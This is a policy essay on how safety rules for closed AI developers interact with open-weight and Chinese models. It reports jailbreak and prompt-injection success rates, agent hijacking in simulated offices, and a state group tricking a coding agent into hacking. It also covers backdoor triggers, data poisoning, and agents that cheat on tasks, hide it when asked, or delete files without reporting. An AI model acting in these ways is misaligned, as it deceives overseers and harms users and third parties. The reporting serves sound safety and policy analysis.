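Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and later restored it with a new classifier, which every customer received at once. If Anthropic had published the weights, people could have kept using the old version.

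AISI notes that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. Once the weights are published, the main protection left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and people with the weights can often undo it cheaply. One person can share the altered copy with thousands of others. Tse and colleagues add that a developer can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

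Labels on AI-generated material have the same weakness. A closed service can add a hidden mark to the images, audio or text it produces, which helps others recognise fakes, but people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the mark out.

Even without an outside filter, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it. Published methods for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused to work on any of ten ExploitBench tasks, in which the model builds an attack step by step and nobody states a criminal purpose. CAISI did not test copies with the refusal training removed, so the results are a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

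GLM-5.3 did worse in Anthropic's tests, where Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose the techniques, which are reasons for some caution about the exact percentages. The Fable 5 episode also shows that Claude's safeguards can fail. Still, the result fits AISI's experience in its own hacking tests of open-weight models, where safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers only had to ask again a few times.

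A company that hosts an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 can filter requests and ban customers, much as Anthropic does. But a banned customer can go to a host with looser rules or rent servers and run the model privately. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models need so much hardware and skill that well-resourced groups pose most of the risk. Epoch AI's $1,000 experiment suggests that criminals with fewer resources may also be able to afford the computing, at least for some attacks.

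### Which users' switching matters

Most people who change models, like Coinbase's engineers, are not trying to hurt anyone. In the earlier example, 100 of every million requests were malicious. If a rule moved 1% of all use to open-weight models, and malicious users were no more likely to move than anyone else, only one of those 100 requests would move.

Malicious users do have more reason to move, because safeguards exist to stop them. For the same reason, many of them may have left already. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking much cheaper. A new duty on Anthropic would neither drive away a criminal who already uses such a model nor stop that person's attacks.

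The best-documented case supports the view that serious attackers want the most capable tool. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group used Anthropic's coding agent for 80 to 90% of the tactical work, after tricking it into treating the attacks as defensive tests. The group chose a closed American product even though it could have downloaded a Chinese model.

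We would probably know less about the campaign if the group had used downloaded weights, because Anthropic could monitor its customers but developers can't see how their models are used on private servers. Known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if criminals use open-weight ones just as often. Open-weight models were also further behind closed ones in 2025, so a group choosing a model today might decide differently.

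An attacker's choice of model depends on both the models' abilities and their safeguards. Suppose a closed model without safeguards completes 70% of attacks and an open-weight one completes 10%, as the best closed model and K3 did in the network test. If the closed model's safeguards block half of the attempts, the attacker still succeeds 35% of the time and has no reason to switch to the open-weight model.

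| Attempts the closed model blocks | Success with the closed model | Success with the open-weight model | Better choice for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 10% | Closed |
| 80% | 14% | 10% | Closed |
| 95% | 3.5% | 10% | Open-weight |

A duty that raises the blocked share from 50% to 95% makes the attacker switch to the open-weight model, where attacks succeed 10% of the time. That is more than the 3.5% that would succeed without the switch, but less than the 35% that succeeded before the duty. An attacker who could do better with the open-weight model before the duty would already have been using it, so on these assumptions, switching by well-informed attackers can reduce the duty's benefit but cannot make attacks succeed more often than they did before it.

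The benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve. If the open-weight model completed 30% of attacks, the attacker would switch once the closed model blocked more than 57% of attempts, compared with 86% in the example above. Making the closed model's safeguards stricter than that would not further reduce this attacker's success rate.

The calculation leaves out the value of monitoring attackers. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service. If stricter rules lead such a group to run models on private servers instead, its attacks may become less capable but also harder to notice and trace. The added difficulty of detection could outweigh a small reduction in the attackers' success, though probably not a large one.

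The argument also assumes that attackers compare models carefully. Some people are merely curious, angry or tempted, and give up after a refusal. They might never look for a less guarded model to carry out an attack, but if a price rise or a late release has already led them to use one for ordinary work, it may not give the refusal that would have stopped them. Switching for innocent reasons can therefore increase the danger from this group.

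Some switching could make other people safer, for instance when security researchers move to another model because a closed one refuses their legitimate work. Fasano and colleagues criticize GLM-5.3 but acknowledge that its abilities can also benefit defenders. Running a model privately lets a hospital or power company examine its own systems without sending details of their weaknesses to an outside company.

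Ordinary customers can affect the danger indirectly, because their payments can help fund a developer's next open-weight model. Zhipu's revenue has roughly doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. Any one rule probably has little effect on that revenue, because customers have switched mostly to save money, and those who use another company's copy of the weights may pay Zhipu nothing.

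## Whether the alternatives are riskier for their own users

A firm that moves its email assistant to a cheaper model may become easier to attack or get work it cannot trust. Most of those who would switch are ordinary firms and people who are unlikely to attack anyone with a model, so these risks apply to far more users than the risk of misuse for hacking or weapons. In tests from 2025 and 2026, open-weight models were usually easier to manipulate than the best closed ones, but closed American models also differed greatly from one another in how easily they could be manipulated.

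### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

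These figures are out of date because DeepSeek has released newer models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, also reported that CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the results describe the weights alone, without any filters in DeepSeek's own service.

CAISI is not neutral. It is part of the Commerce Department and is the AI industry's main contact in the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence". When the results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

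The choice of comparison models also affected the results. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but it based this on a single American model, which did similar work for 35% less. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini. A comparison with Claude Opus 4 would probably have favoured DeepSeek, because Opus cost far more per token. GPT-5 mini was still a reasonable choice, since buyers want the cheapest model that can do the job.

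CAISI later published results that favoured Chinese models, which makes deliberate bias less likely. In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It explained that it chose GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison after ruling out American models that performed much worse than V4 Pro or cost much more per token. That evaluation covered only ability and cost, so it did not update the 2025 results on security or slant.

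### Agents that follow hostile text

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in emails, websites or code that an agent is likely to read. CAISI calls this agent hijacking, and others call it indirect prompt injection. In the 2025 tests, which were run in a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

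Even an agent that summarises invoices is exposed to attack, because invoices come from outside the company. A successful attack produces a wrong summary if the agent can only write summaries, but if it can also pay the invoices, the attacker may get the money.

In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. Testers placed hostile text in all three to try to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. They chose the most effective of 31 attacks publicly available online for each model and situation. None of the attacks they used hijacked GLM-5.2.

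CAISI then used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model, and found that GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task, delivered one way, in five runs. It is still the more useful result for a company facing determined attackers, because a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public.

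The improvement does not extend to every open-weight model. Gray Swan, an American company that tests AI security, measured how often at least one of 15 different attacks hijacked each model. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the best and worst results. If each attack had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, then

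chance of at least one success in 15 = 1 − (1 − p)^15

and solving for p gives the last column below.

| Model | Weights | At least one success in 15 attacks | Implied chance per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia, US) | Open | 94.3% | 17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Open | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google, US) | Closed | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, US) | Closed | 2.3% | 0.16% |

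If attacks were independent, these figures would mean that 100 hostile messages would almost certainly hijack Kimi K3.1 Pro at least once and would have about a 14% chance of hijacking Gemini 4 Argon. These chances are only a rough guide, because a model vulnerable to one attack is often vulnerable to similar ones. Whichever model it uses, a company therefore needs to limit what an agent can do without a person's approval.

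The most vulnerable model in the table comes from Nvidia, an American company that has joined the White House's voluntary commitments, so customers who avoid Chinese models do not necessarily avoid this risk.

Gray Swan works closely with the American developers whose models it tests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied a large public contest in hijacking agents, include staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and its British counterpart. American developers may therefore know more about this style of attack than their Chinese rivals. But Gray Swan is also developing new safety tests with Nvidia, and Nvidia's model still came last.

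### Harmful answers

A model's refusals also protect the business that uses it. If a shop's public chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the shop has to deal with the consequences, even if it doesn't know which company trained the model.

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. An employee asking ordinary questions is therefore unlikely to receive a dangerous answer by accident. But a simple bypass raised the figure to as much as 99.4%. A public chatbot is more exposed because some visitors will try to get around its safeguards for fun.

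Attacks also succeed against closed models, though usually less often. In November 2026, participants in a Gray Swan contest attacked 24 models without knowing which was which. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and in 11.4% against the least resistant, again Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Comparisons of how often models refuse requests depend heavily on the filters around each model. CAISI compared an unfiltered GLM-5.2 with filtered American models, so its results apply best to a company that would run the weights itself without adding filters. A company using a host that screens requests could get better protection than those results suggest.

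Anzen Research ran into the same issue when it compared Moonshot's own Kimi K3 service with another host running the same weights. It warned that some of its refusal figures measured the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. A customer who moves from a developer's service to a cheaper host may therefore lose safeguards without changing models.

### Cheating and unreliable work

Agents sometimes cheat by making a task look finished without doing it properly. Developers call this reward hacking, because models can learn it in training when cheating earns the same reward as honest work. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of this behaviour on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

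*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each version. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across the scenarios.

| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 1.1% |
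| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 14.1% |
| The four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | Closed | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models, which include ones from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot, cheated more than any OpenAI or Anthropic model in the table, but less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who switched from GPT-6.2 Astra to the best of the four would get an agent that cheated about 20 times as often in these tests.

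These results complicate the critics' argument, which assumes that covered models are safer. Google and xAI are both large American developers covered by the new laws. Someone who leaves Claude Fable 5.2 for Grok 4.7 still uses a covered developer's agent, but one that cheated 12 times as often. The laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but they do not limit how often their models cheat on office work.

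The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its small difference from GPT-6.2 Sol may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for its gap with the open-weight models. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

Cheating is worse for users when the agent also hides it. In July 2026, AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) put the cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. AISI counted any action outside the task's limits or explicitly forbidden, so its rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's. A business that keeps its closed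 model still needs to check the agent's work.

Some models also do worse work than their published scores suggest. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 was close to V4 Pro on both tests. One possible reason is that developers can train models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test.

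DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI put the gap at eight months. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw the results, which makes it harder to argue that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. A company that chooses a model by public scores could therefore get a weaker one than it expected.

Both coding tests check whether a program works, not whether it is secure, so the scores are poor evidence about which models write insecure code. A program can pass every check and still let a stranger read the customer database. Hijacking adds another risk for programmers, because an agent that follows instructions hidden in someone else's code could insert a security flaw. A company that ships AI-written software needs a security review whichever model wrote it.

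### Political slant and hidden behaviour

Political slant is mostly a property of a model's weights. A model that learned in training to repeat the Chinese government's account of an event will do so whether it runs on a server in Beijing or Virginia. The developer's own service may also filter political topics, and moving to another host removes only those filters.

People can change the slant by training the model further. Dolphin, the fine-tuned copy of Qwen 2 that Howard described, answered differently about Taiwan than the original did. But users have to notice a slant before they can correct it, and omissions are harder to notice than false statements.

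How much a Chinese model's political bias matters depends on what the model is used for. A company that uses it to sort support requests may never raise a topic on which Beijing has an official view. A school or newspaper is more exposed, because students or readers may take the answers as neutral.

CAISI's 2025 figure also covers only inaccurate narratives from the Chinese Communist Party, so it cannot show whether American models have biases of their own. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did not repeat the test.

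A more serious worry is that a model might behave normally until a particular word or situation triggers different behavior. A developer could train such a trigger into a model, or someone else could plant one by tampering with the training data. Inspecting the downloaded weights would not reveal it, because nobody can read billions of numbers as they would read a program. Testers could also miss it unless they happened to try the right word or situation.

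CAISI did not list any such trigger among its main findings on DeepSeek's models or GLM-5.2, but it was not testing for one. Customers of closed models face the same uncertainty. They cannot examine the weights and have to trust the developer, although they can at least hold an American supplier to a contract.

### Where the model runs

How exposed users' data is depends much more on who runs the model than on who trained it. People who use a Chinese company's own app or API send their requests to that company, which has to obey Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law's requirement that organisations support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on China in April 2025, alleged that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China and created security weaknesses for its users. The committee is a political body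 and used strong language, but its complaint about data concerned the app, not copies of the weights on American machines.

The weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves, so the choice of host changes some risks and leaves others as they were.

| Who runs the model | Who receives the requests | Filters around the model | Slant in the weights | Who decides on updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its Chinese developer | The developer, under Chinese law | The developer's | Remains | The developer |
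| An American or European host | The host, under its own country's law | The host's, if it has any | Remains | The host |
| The user | Nobody outside | Only what the user adds | Remains | The user |

An agent whose model runs in-house can still leak data if it has internet access. Hostile text in a message or on a website could cause it to email a confidential file to a stranger. A hospital that replaces a well-defended closed model with an easily hijacked one on its own servers stops sharing records with a supplier, but may make them easier to steal. The hospital can reduce that danger by cutting off the agent's access to outside messages and websites, but this also makes the agent less useful.

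### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safeguards

Developers train refusals into the same weights that hold everything else a model has learned. Further training changes those weights, so it can weaken the refusals even when the new examples are unrelated to them. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which harmless, widely used training data had this effect.

A company that trains a model further may weaken its safety training without noticing. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did this with small changes, and standard tests often missed the damage. A law firm that trains a model on contracts, for example, will probably check whether the model has become better at reading contracts, but not whether it still refuses to write malware.

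*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1 to 5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated subjects. In a set of 10,000 examples, that would be 100 to 500 bad ones, which a company could easily overlook if it collected the examples automatically.

The original developer's safety tests are less informative about a fine-tuned copy than about the original model. Companies like Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which build legal products on Chinese models, need to repeat the tests after each round of training. They have the money and the commercial reasons to do so. Most of the people behind the more than 100,000 published versions of Qwen probably don't, and someone who downloads one of those versions may know nothing about how its maker trained it.

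Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards in closed models when a developer lets customers train their own versions. But the developer still runs the altered model, so it can inspect the training data and keep its filters in place.

Copies of a model can also inherit its flaws. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, the same weakness can make all of them fail in similar ways. A business that buys legal assistants from two different companies to guard against errors may not realise that both run on Kimi.

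### What users gain from open weights

Some users are safer with an open-weight model. A doctor with an unreliable internet connection can run one locally without sending patients' records anywhere. People who speak a language that the big companies neglect can train a model to use it better.

Open weights also helped Hugging Face investigate an attack. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers obstructed the work. Axios reported that the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

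Outsiders can examine an open-weight model in ways that the developer of a closed one rarely permits. They can study what happens inside it as it produces an answer, repeat one another's tests and check the developer's promises. Anzen Research published the logs and settings from its audit of Kimi K3, so others can look for mistakes. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned and published *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Ubicloud has an interest in the result because it may profit from hosting such models, but other testers can download the same weights and check it.

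Users who run a model themselves also decide when it changes. They can keep the exact version they tested, and no developer or government can switch it off overnight, as happened with Claude Fable 5. This matters for a medical device or a bank's fraud checks, where a small change in behaviour may require weeks of new tests.

With that control, the user also has to install every fix. A company that keeps the same open-weight model for two years gets the same answers, but attackers keep improving. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that simple orders to ignore earlier instructions used to work, while attackers now write long passages that look like part of the agent's normal work. A model that resisted most attacks when first tested may resist far fewer two years later.

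## When switching would cancel the safety gain, and which rules limit it

A rule can make a covered model safer and still increase total harm if enough people switch to a much riskier one. The number who would have to switch depends on how much safer the rule makes the covered model and how harmful the alternative is.

### The break-even share

Let h0 be the expected harm from one use of the covered model before the rule, h1 the expected harm after it, and hA the expected harm from one use of the alternative. Expected harm is an average that counts both how likely damage is and how large it would be. Suppose all use starts on the covered model, a share s moves to the alternative because of the rule, and total use stays the same. The average harm per use is then

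(1 − s) × h1 + s × hA

The rule reduces total harm if this is less than h0. Rearranging gives

h1 + s × (hA − h1) < h0

s < (h0 − h1) ÷ (hA − h1)

The last step works only if hA is greater than h1. Otherwise, everyone who switches moves to a model that is at least as safe, so switching cannot reduce the gain.

| h0 | h1 | hA | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 29% |
| 10 | 6 | 11 | 80% |
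| 10 | 6 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | None (the formula gives 200%) |
| 10 | 9.9 | 20 | 1% |

*Invented values, in arbitrary units of harm per use.*

If the alternative is twice as harmful as the covered model was before the rule, the rule does more harm than good once 29% of use has moved to the alternative. If the alternative is only slightly more harmful, the threshold is 80%. If it is no more harmful than the covered model was (hA ≤ h0), switching cannot leave the public worse off than before the rule, because even people who switch face no more harm than they did then. If the two are equally harmful, the gain disappears only if everyone switches.

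The rule in the last row barely improves the covered model, as a duty to publish documents might, so a little switching can cancel its benefit. The fraction of the gain that switching cancels is s divided by the break-even share. At the published estimates of compliance cost, only 0.03% of one large developer's users would move to open-weight or Chinese models, and even the rule in the last row would keep 97% of its benefit. If compliance cost ten times as much, about 0.29% would move, which would cancel 1% of the gain in the first row and 29% in the last. A 10% price rise would move about 4% of users, which would cancel 14% of the gain in the first row and make the rule in the last row harmful.

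These figures treat every open-weight or Chinese model as riskier, which overstates the loss. The share s includes only users who leave because of the rule, so it excludes Lindy and Coinbase, which moved to save money.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every user causes the same average harm, although a few people may cause nearly all of it. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 users are attackers, who each cause 1,000 units of harm before the rule, 600 after it and 2,000 with the alternative, and that the other 990 cause none. The averages are again 10, 6 and 20. The gain disappears if three attackers, or 0.3% of all users, switch, while hundreds of harmless users could switch without any effect. A survey of how many customers switched would therefore be of very little use for judging safety unless it also recorded who they were.

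Attackers who do more harm after switching must not have looked for the alternative before, since it would already have served them better. Users without bad intentions can also add to the harm if their poorly protected agents leak other people's data.

Rare catastrophes make expected harm hard to estimate. If ordinary misuse costs $1 billion a year and there is also a 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the catastrophe adds $10 billion a year to the expected harm, ten times as much as ordinary misuse. Yet there is a 99% chance that no such catastrophe would happen in ten years, so the records from that period would probably look the same whether a model doubled this risk or removed it. Tests of dangerous abilities can partly make up for the missing data, but turning a test score into a probability requires a lot of guesswork.

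Total use can also change. A company that moves to a cheaper model may use it more, and if people who switch use the new model m times as much, the break-even share becomes

(h0 − h1) ÷ (m × hA − h1)

With an alternative at 11, the share that must switch to cancel the safety gain falls from 80% to 25% if those who switch double their use. The formula leaves out the added benefits of more use and what users lose when a covered model becomes slower or refuses legitimate work.

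### Whether slowing American developers also slows Chinese ones

The formula also treats hA as fixed, but the alternatives keep improving, and some of that improvement may depend on American models and chips. If so, a rule that slowed American developers might slow Chinese developers too, and Chinese models would then catch up more slowly than critics fear.

Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. It is a normal way for a company to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model, but American developers forbid rivals to use it on theirs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China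 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security.

This is hard to stop partly because the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce. In PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding unauthorised distillation to looking for needles in a haystack. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to train a model from scratch, but developers need much less for the later stages, in which a model learns to reason through problems and use tools.

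In July, American officials accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other companies' models and credited its own innovations, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared on July 16, so its answers could have influenced only the end of K3's training.

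More direct evidence of dependence came in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The source was unnamed, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters could be late for many other reasons.

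Anthropic had strengthened those safeguards in several ways, including by stopping customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Such measures can also drive away legitimate users. When Fable 5 launched, it passed suspected distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 without telling the customer. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the rerouting visible two days later (Stimson Center, *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, 2026).

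Chinese developers also depend on advanced chips. The United States restricts the sale of these chips to China, but the developers could rent them in data centres elsewhere. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions this way, according to BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. The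 chips DeepSeek used for V3 would score about 16,000 each, so the threshold is about 750 of them.

With 750 such chips, DeepSeek would have needed about five months to train V3. A model at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 15 months if the chips ran at a third of their top speed. Developers can still use chips inside China or apply for a licence, but the rule makes it much harder to rent enough computing power to train a new flagship model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

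Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. The same restrictions could delay GLM-5.5's release into 2027. Other American decisions work against the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China gives Chinese developers more computing power than they would otherwise have.

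How much a duty on American developers would slow Chinese ones depends on how much the Chinese developers copy from American models. Suppose a duty delays American releases by three months. If a Chinese developer could improve only by copying those models, it would also lose three months and the American lead would stay the same. If it copied nothing, the lead would shrink by three months. If half of its progress came from copying, the lead would shrink by six weeks. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from copying. The argument applies only to duties that delay releases, since requiring a developer to publish a safety framework does not keep its models' answers from people who want to copy them.

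Graylin and Rosenwasser take the opposite view of restrictions. They note that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls, and suggest that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper, more self-sufficient systems. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released on November 23, may be an example. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

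Smuggling also weakens the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US prosecution of a network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is over 5,000 chips, or about seven times the new rental threshold.

The narrowing gap does not prove that the controls failed, because Chinese developers might have caught up sooner without them. For most of that period they could also rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. The November rule is a better test, but any effect on new models will take months to appear.

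### Cheaper duties and duties that bring a benefit

The simplest way to reduce switching is to make compliance cheap. Because compliance is hardest for small developers, lawmakers often exempt them or ask less of them. This protects start-ups but leaves more models outside the rules. Zhipu earned too little revenue to face SB 53's strictest duties, although its GLM-5.3 was one of the best open-weight models at hacking.

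Governments could instead keep the duty and pay part of the cost. Outside evaluation made up 29% of The Future Society's cost estimate for a very large model, so a public body that evaluated models for free would cut the developer's cost by that share. The tests would still take place, and the developer would have less reason to raise prices.

A duty can also include a benefit for the developer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers choose to be inspected by private bodies that the government licenses and supervises. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

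This protection could make a certified model better for users. A company that no longer fears a lawsuit over every missed attack has less reason to refuse legitimate requests that look suspicious. It also has less reason to prevent misuse, so the scheme depends on the inspectors being stricter than the courts would have been. Ball acknowledges that some likely requirements, such as monitoring how people use a model, are often impossible for developers who publish weights. These developers might have to stay outside the scheme and risk being sued.

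Ball would also regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models constantly and a fixed threshold soon covers many ordinary ones. That would help with models like GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability came from further training of an older base. It would not solve the problem of anonymous fine-tuners, who may not have a company.

### Foreign developers and the companies that host their models

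A regulator can most easily influence foreign developers that want customers in its territory. If Moonshot earned 5% of its $300 million annual revenue in Europe, its European revenue would be $15 million. Complying with the AI Act would cost about $1.6 million by The Future Society's estimate, so it would be worthwhile if ignoring the law carried more than an 11% chance of losing a year's European revenue. Large markets can raise standards abroad this way, and a developer that has tested a model for Europe may as well sell the tested version everywhere.

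The threat of enforcement works only if authorities are likely to carry it out and the developer has something to lose. Strict enforcement may also lead a developer to leave the market, as Meta did with one of its Llama models, while people keep downloading the weights from elsewhere.

Regulators can more easily reach companies that host models, because many have offices and assets in the countries where they do business. In 2025, the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). No host could honestly guarantee a model's security, so the order might have had the effect of a ban. A narrower duty to run standard tests and filters would be more practical.

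Suppose the formula's values are 10, 6 and 20, and filters on hosted copies reduce the alternative's harm from 20 to 12. If everyone who switched used a filtered host, the break-even share would rise from 29% to 67%. If half of them ran the weights privately without filters, it would rise only to 40%.

Strict duties on hosts would also encourage more people to run models themselves. Gomes warns that restrictions can move people from auditable services to settings nobody can audit. He cites a survey by the research company Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. He expects fewer people to move if governments also offer subsidised, monitored cloud services, though some would still avoid them.

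The law can also place duties on businesses that put AI into their products. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for certain kinds of damage even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. A company that sells a product built on Kimi would be responsible for defects whether or not Moonshot followed the AI Act. The directive may also reach commercial fine-tuners who use too little computing to count as providers under that act. It gives them a reason to test their models but has little effect on hobbyists or criminals.

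### Public testing, American open models and better defences

Governments can test an open-weight model without passing a law. The British and American institutes published their joint results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, which gave hosts and customers some warning. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that American policy on Chinese models should include tests and common standards as well as restrictions.

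Testing mainly affects people who want a safe model. After a bad result, a bank can switch models or add filters to the one it has. But the test does not change the weights, and a criminal could use a high hacking score to choose which model to download. Public testing is most useful before release, when the developer can still make the model safer or withhold it.

Supporting open-weight models from American or European companies changes which models people switch to when they leave a closed one. It reduces political concerns about China, and the developers are easier to regulate. It does not guarantee a more secure model, as Nvidia's result in Gray Swan's hijacking tests shows.

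Good domestic models could also lead more people to leave closed ones. If the share who leave doubles from 4% to 8% while the alternative's harm falls from 20 to 12, the added harm from switching, s × (hA − h1), falls only from 0.56 to 0.48. Subsidies would do more for safety if they paid for testing and safeguards as well as training.

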